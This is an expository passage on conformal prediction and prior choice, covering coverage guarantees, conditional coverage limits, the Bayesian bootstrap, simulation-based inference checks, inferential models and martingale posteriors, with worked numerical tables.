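In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prior matters. They used linear regression to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients, with two different priors for the noise standard deviation. The wide prior had a scale of 1 and the narrow one a scale of 0.02, which is far too small for these data. The target was 80% coverage, and the table shows averages over 50 random splits.

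| Method | Coverage, wide prior | Coverage, narrow prior | Width, wide prior | Width, narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian credible interval | 78.5% | 49.2% | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| Full conformal with Bayesian score | 79.2% | 79.2% | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 80.1% | 80.0% | 1.87 | 1.87 |

The bad prior made the credible intervals unreliable but had almost no effect on the conformal ones. If a model gives every prediction about the same spread, the order of the scores depends only on the sizes of the errors. The narrow prior reduced the spread the model predicted, but it hardly changed the order of the actual errors.

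Every prior has reliable predictive coverage after recalibration, so that coverage cannot single out one prior. The same is true of Melev and Kauermann's recalibration, where it works. We can learn about the prior only from the coverage before recalibration.

Wu and colleagues also aimed for a stronger guarantee, that coverage would be at least 80% for 80% of calibration sets. With about 77 calibration points, this should require average coverage of about 84%. Their average of 80% suggests that the method did not achieve this guarantee here.

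### Width and the distribution of errors

The prior still affects how wide the sets are and which cases they miss. Suppose half of all loads are steady and half fluctuate, and the network's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree for steady loads and 3 degrees for fluctuating ones. Three engineers each divide every error by the standard deviation their prior assumes, then apply the conformal cutoff. The table assumes plenty of held-out data.

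| Assumed standard deviations (steady, fluctuating) | Interval, steady | Interval, fluctuating | Coverage, steady | Coverage, fluctuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (correct) | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% |
| equal | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 3 and 1 (reversed) | ±11.53 | ±3.84 | 100% | 80% |

All three have 90% coverage on average. But the reversed prior's intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the correct prior's, and all its misses occur on the fluctuating loads.

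*Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* (Hoff, 2021) shows why we cannot use theory alone to choose the prior that gives the smallest prediction sets. For exchangeable measurements, Hoff proves that scoring outcomes by a prior's predictive density gives the smallest expected set among methods with the same coverage, when we average the size over that same prior. Every prior is therefore the best one if the truth is drawn from it. Hoff adds that a prior that allows only normal distributions still gives exact coverage for every continuous distribution, though the sets may be large if the truth is far from normal.

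An engineer can instead compare interval widths on real data, but she needs data beyond the calibration set. An exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book shows that if she calibrates two models and keeps the one with smaller errors on the calibration set, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. She also loses the guarantee if she tries several priors on the calibration set and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals.

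### Coverage at every input

The engineer with the equal-noise prior would like 90% coverage for each load, not just on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution. The argument takes three steps:

1. Choose any load x and any temperature y, however absurd. Alter the true distribution slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε a reading is exactly (x, y).
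2. Under the altered distribution, a load of exactly x always comes with temperature y. A method with 90% coverage at every input must therefore include y in its set at x at least 90% of the time.
3. With n readings, we can tell the altered distribution from the true one with probability at most nε. The method must therefore include y at least 90% − nε of the time under the true distribution too. Since ε can be as small as we like, the figure is 90%.

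This applies to every temperature y, so the set at x is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. The engineer could do as well by ignoring the data, reporting the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

She can still choose groups in advance and get coverage within each one by computing a separate cutoff for it. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine held-out readings. This stricter coverage requirement removes the last effect of the prior in this example. With separate cutoffs for steady and fluctuating loads, all three priors in the table give the same intervals, ±1.64 and ±4.93, because under each prior, all errors within a group are divided by the same assumed standard deviation. The groups can also be defined by the outcome, so that a diagnostic system has 90% coverage among patients with a rare disease.

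Another remedy, which does not require naming the groups, is to use 99% intervals. These miss at most 1% of all cases, so any group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases has at least 90% coverage. However, all the intervals become wider, and the engineer needs at least 99 held-out readings.

Average coverage can also hide sets that are obviously wrong. In a test on breast cancer diagnosis with an 80% coverage target, Wu and colleagues' prediction sets contained 0.83 labels on average, so at least 17% were empty. The classifier was right much more than 80% of the time, and the method reached its target by leaving out labels. An empty set always misses the true label, and anyone can see that it is empty, so these cases form a recognizable subset in Fisher's sense.

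### Changing conditions and unknown parameters

The guarantee also fails if new cases are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. If the processor later runs only under fluctuating loads, the equal-noise prior's coverage drops from 90% to 80%, and the engineer can't see this coming from the original data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe weighted versions of the method that can correct for some changes in the mix of inputs or labels, but the engineer has to know or estimate how the mix has changed.

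Even when the conformal guarantee holds, it applies to outcomes, not parameters. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) does build conformal regions for parameters, by treating posterior draws as the exchangeable data. But its guarantee is about how much posterior probability the region contains, so a region built from a bad posterior can still miss the true parameter.

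### The Bayesian bootstrap

Some methods calibrate on held-out data but don't use the ranked cutoff that provides the coverage guarantee. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) gives every training point a random weight and looks at how the prediction changes. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with a single concentration parameter. A low concentration makes the weights very uneven, which spreads out the predictions. Retraining a network for every set of weights would take too long, so Gibson estimates the effect of each set with a linear approximation, then chooses the concentration that gives the best coverage or log score on held-out data.

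Gibson compared this bootstrap method with a Bayesian neural network on ten test functions. Both methods' 90% intervals had an average coverage of 86%. Coverage for individual functions ranged from 70% to 97.5% with the bootstrap and from 75% to 92.5% with the Bayesian network. Gibson's text gives the Bayesian network's coverage as around 55%, which conflicts with the paper's table.

The bootstrap had a better average log score than the Bayesian network, −2.22 against −2.56, but it scored better on only three of the ten functions. Without one of them, the Bayesian network would have had the better average. On California house prices, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained 89.1% of outcomes, and dropout's contained 94.7%. The bootstrap may be useful where it works, but these results give little reason to prefer it to a standard conformal cutoff, which would have guaranteed the average coverage.

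### Coverage checks with a simulator

Coverage for parameters is easy to measure when the data come from a simulator, because the true values are known. In simulation-based inference, scientists have a program that generates data for any parameter values, but they cannot calculate the likelihood. They train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to produce an approximate posterior.

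Researchers check the network by drawing new parameters from the prior, simulating data, and counting how often the 95% credible regions contain the true values. Like simulation-based calibration, this test can detect errors in the computation but not in the prior. They can also test the prior by fixing one parameter value and simulating many datasets from it.

In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) shows that learned posteriors can be overconfident and argues that this is worse than underconfidence, because intervals that are too narrow can lead scientists to reject a correct theory, while intervals that are too wide only delay the rejection of a wrong one. One proposed remedy, called balancing, adds a training penalty that discourages overconfidence, and the resulting posteriors were often close to calibrated or underconfident. The other is a Bayesian neural network,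 which needs a prior over the network's weights as well as one over the simulator's parameters. Delaunoy designed the weight prior for reliability instead of deriving it from a symmetry, and this method reduced overconfidence even with few simulations.

### Inferential models

Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, proposes a way to get coverage for parameters without a prior. An inferential model gives each hypothesis a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It starts from the relative likelihood R(x, θ), which is the likelihood of θ divided by the highest likelihood of any parameter value. The possibility of θ is then

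π(θ) = P_θ{R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)},

the probability that a new dataset X, generated with parameter θ, would fit θ no better than the observed data x do. This is a p-value. The possibility of a hypothesis is the highest possibility of any θ that it includes, and it serves as an upper limit on the hypothesis's probability. The lower limit is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite hypothesis.

The five processor readings from earlier have a mean of 74 degrees and s/√5 equal to 1. If we use the best-fitting σ for each μ, the possibility of μ is the probability that a t variable with 4 degrees of freedom is at least |μ − 74| away from zero. This is 1 at 74 degrees and 0.116 at 76. The hypothesis that the true mean is below 76 therefore has a probability between 0.884 and 1. The right Haar posterior gives it a probability of 0.942.

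Martin calls such a model valid because true hypotheses rarely get a low possibility. The possibility of the true θ is 0.05 or less in at most 5% of datasets, and any true hypothesis has at least as high a possibility because it includes the true θ. This guarantee holds for all hypotheses at once, which no ordinary posterior can achieve. For example, suppose we measure θ once, with a standard error of 1, and use a flat prior. The hypothesis that θ is more than 0.01 away from its true value is false, but its posterior probability is at least 99.2% for every dataset.

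A Bayesian can reply that such a narrow range deserves a low probability, but the problem can have practical consequences. Michael Balch and colleagues raised it in 2019 for satellite collisions. If we know two satellites' positions only roughly, the posterior probability of a collision is low even when they are about to collide.

For people who want a single distribution, Martin also constructs one that gives each 95% confidence set a probability of exactly 95%, and likewise for every other level:

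1. Draw a number α uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw θ from the boundary of the confidence set with level 1 − α.

For the processor's mean, the boundary is the two ends of the interval. If we choose each end with equal probability, we get the right Haar posterior. Martin proves more generally that the right Haar posterior satisfies the same condition when a model has a suitable group.

This does not make the right Haar posterior unique. If we always chose the upper end, the distribution would still give every confidence interval the correct probability, but it would also imply that the mean is certainly above 74 degrees. Martin recommends drawing uniformly from the boundary, which is sensible but an extra assumption. If a model has several groups, as the bivariate normal does, each group's right Haar posterior qualifies.

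The method would also be impractical for a network with millions of weights, because it requires the distribution of the relative likelihood at every parameter value.

### Predicting the next data point

Martingale posteriors, which Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker introduced in the early 2020s, replace the prior with a rule for predicting the next data point. They rest on the idea that we are uncertain about a parameter only because we have not seen all the data. We use the rule to simulate the next data point, add it to the dataset, and continue for thousands of steps. We then calculate the parameter from the completed dataset. Repeating this process many times gives a distribution for the parameter. The rule's forecasts must stay the same on average as simulated data are added, which is the defining property of a martingale.

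For nine passes in ten tests, three simple rules lead to three familiar posteriors:

| Probability that the next test is a pass | Resulting distribution of the success rate | Equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| (passes + 1)/(tests + 2) | Beta(10, 2) | flat in p |
| (passes + 1/2)/(tests + 1) | Beta(9.5, 1.5) | Jeffreys |
| passes/tests | Beta(9, 1) | flat in log-odds |

The choice of prior has become a choice of prediction rule. This helps when forecasts are easier to judge than priors, as with a network whose weights have no clear meaning. But a prediction rule does not guarantee coverage. After ten passes in ten, the last rule predicts a pass forever, leaving the engineer certain that the system never fails. If the true success rate is 0.99, the rule's 95% intervals contain that rate in only 9% of datasets, compared with 90.4% for the Jeffreys intervals.
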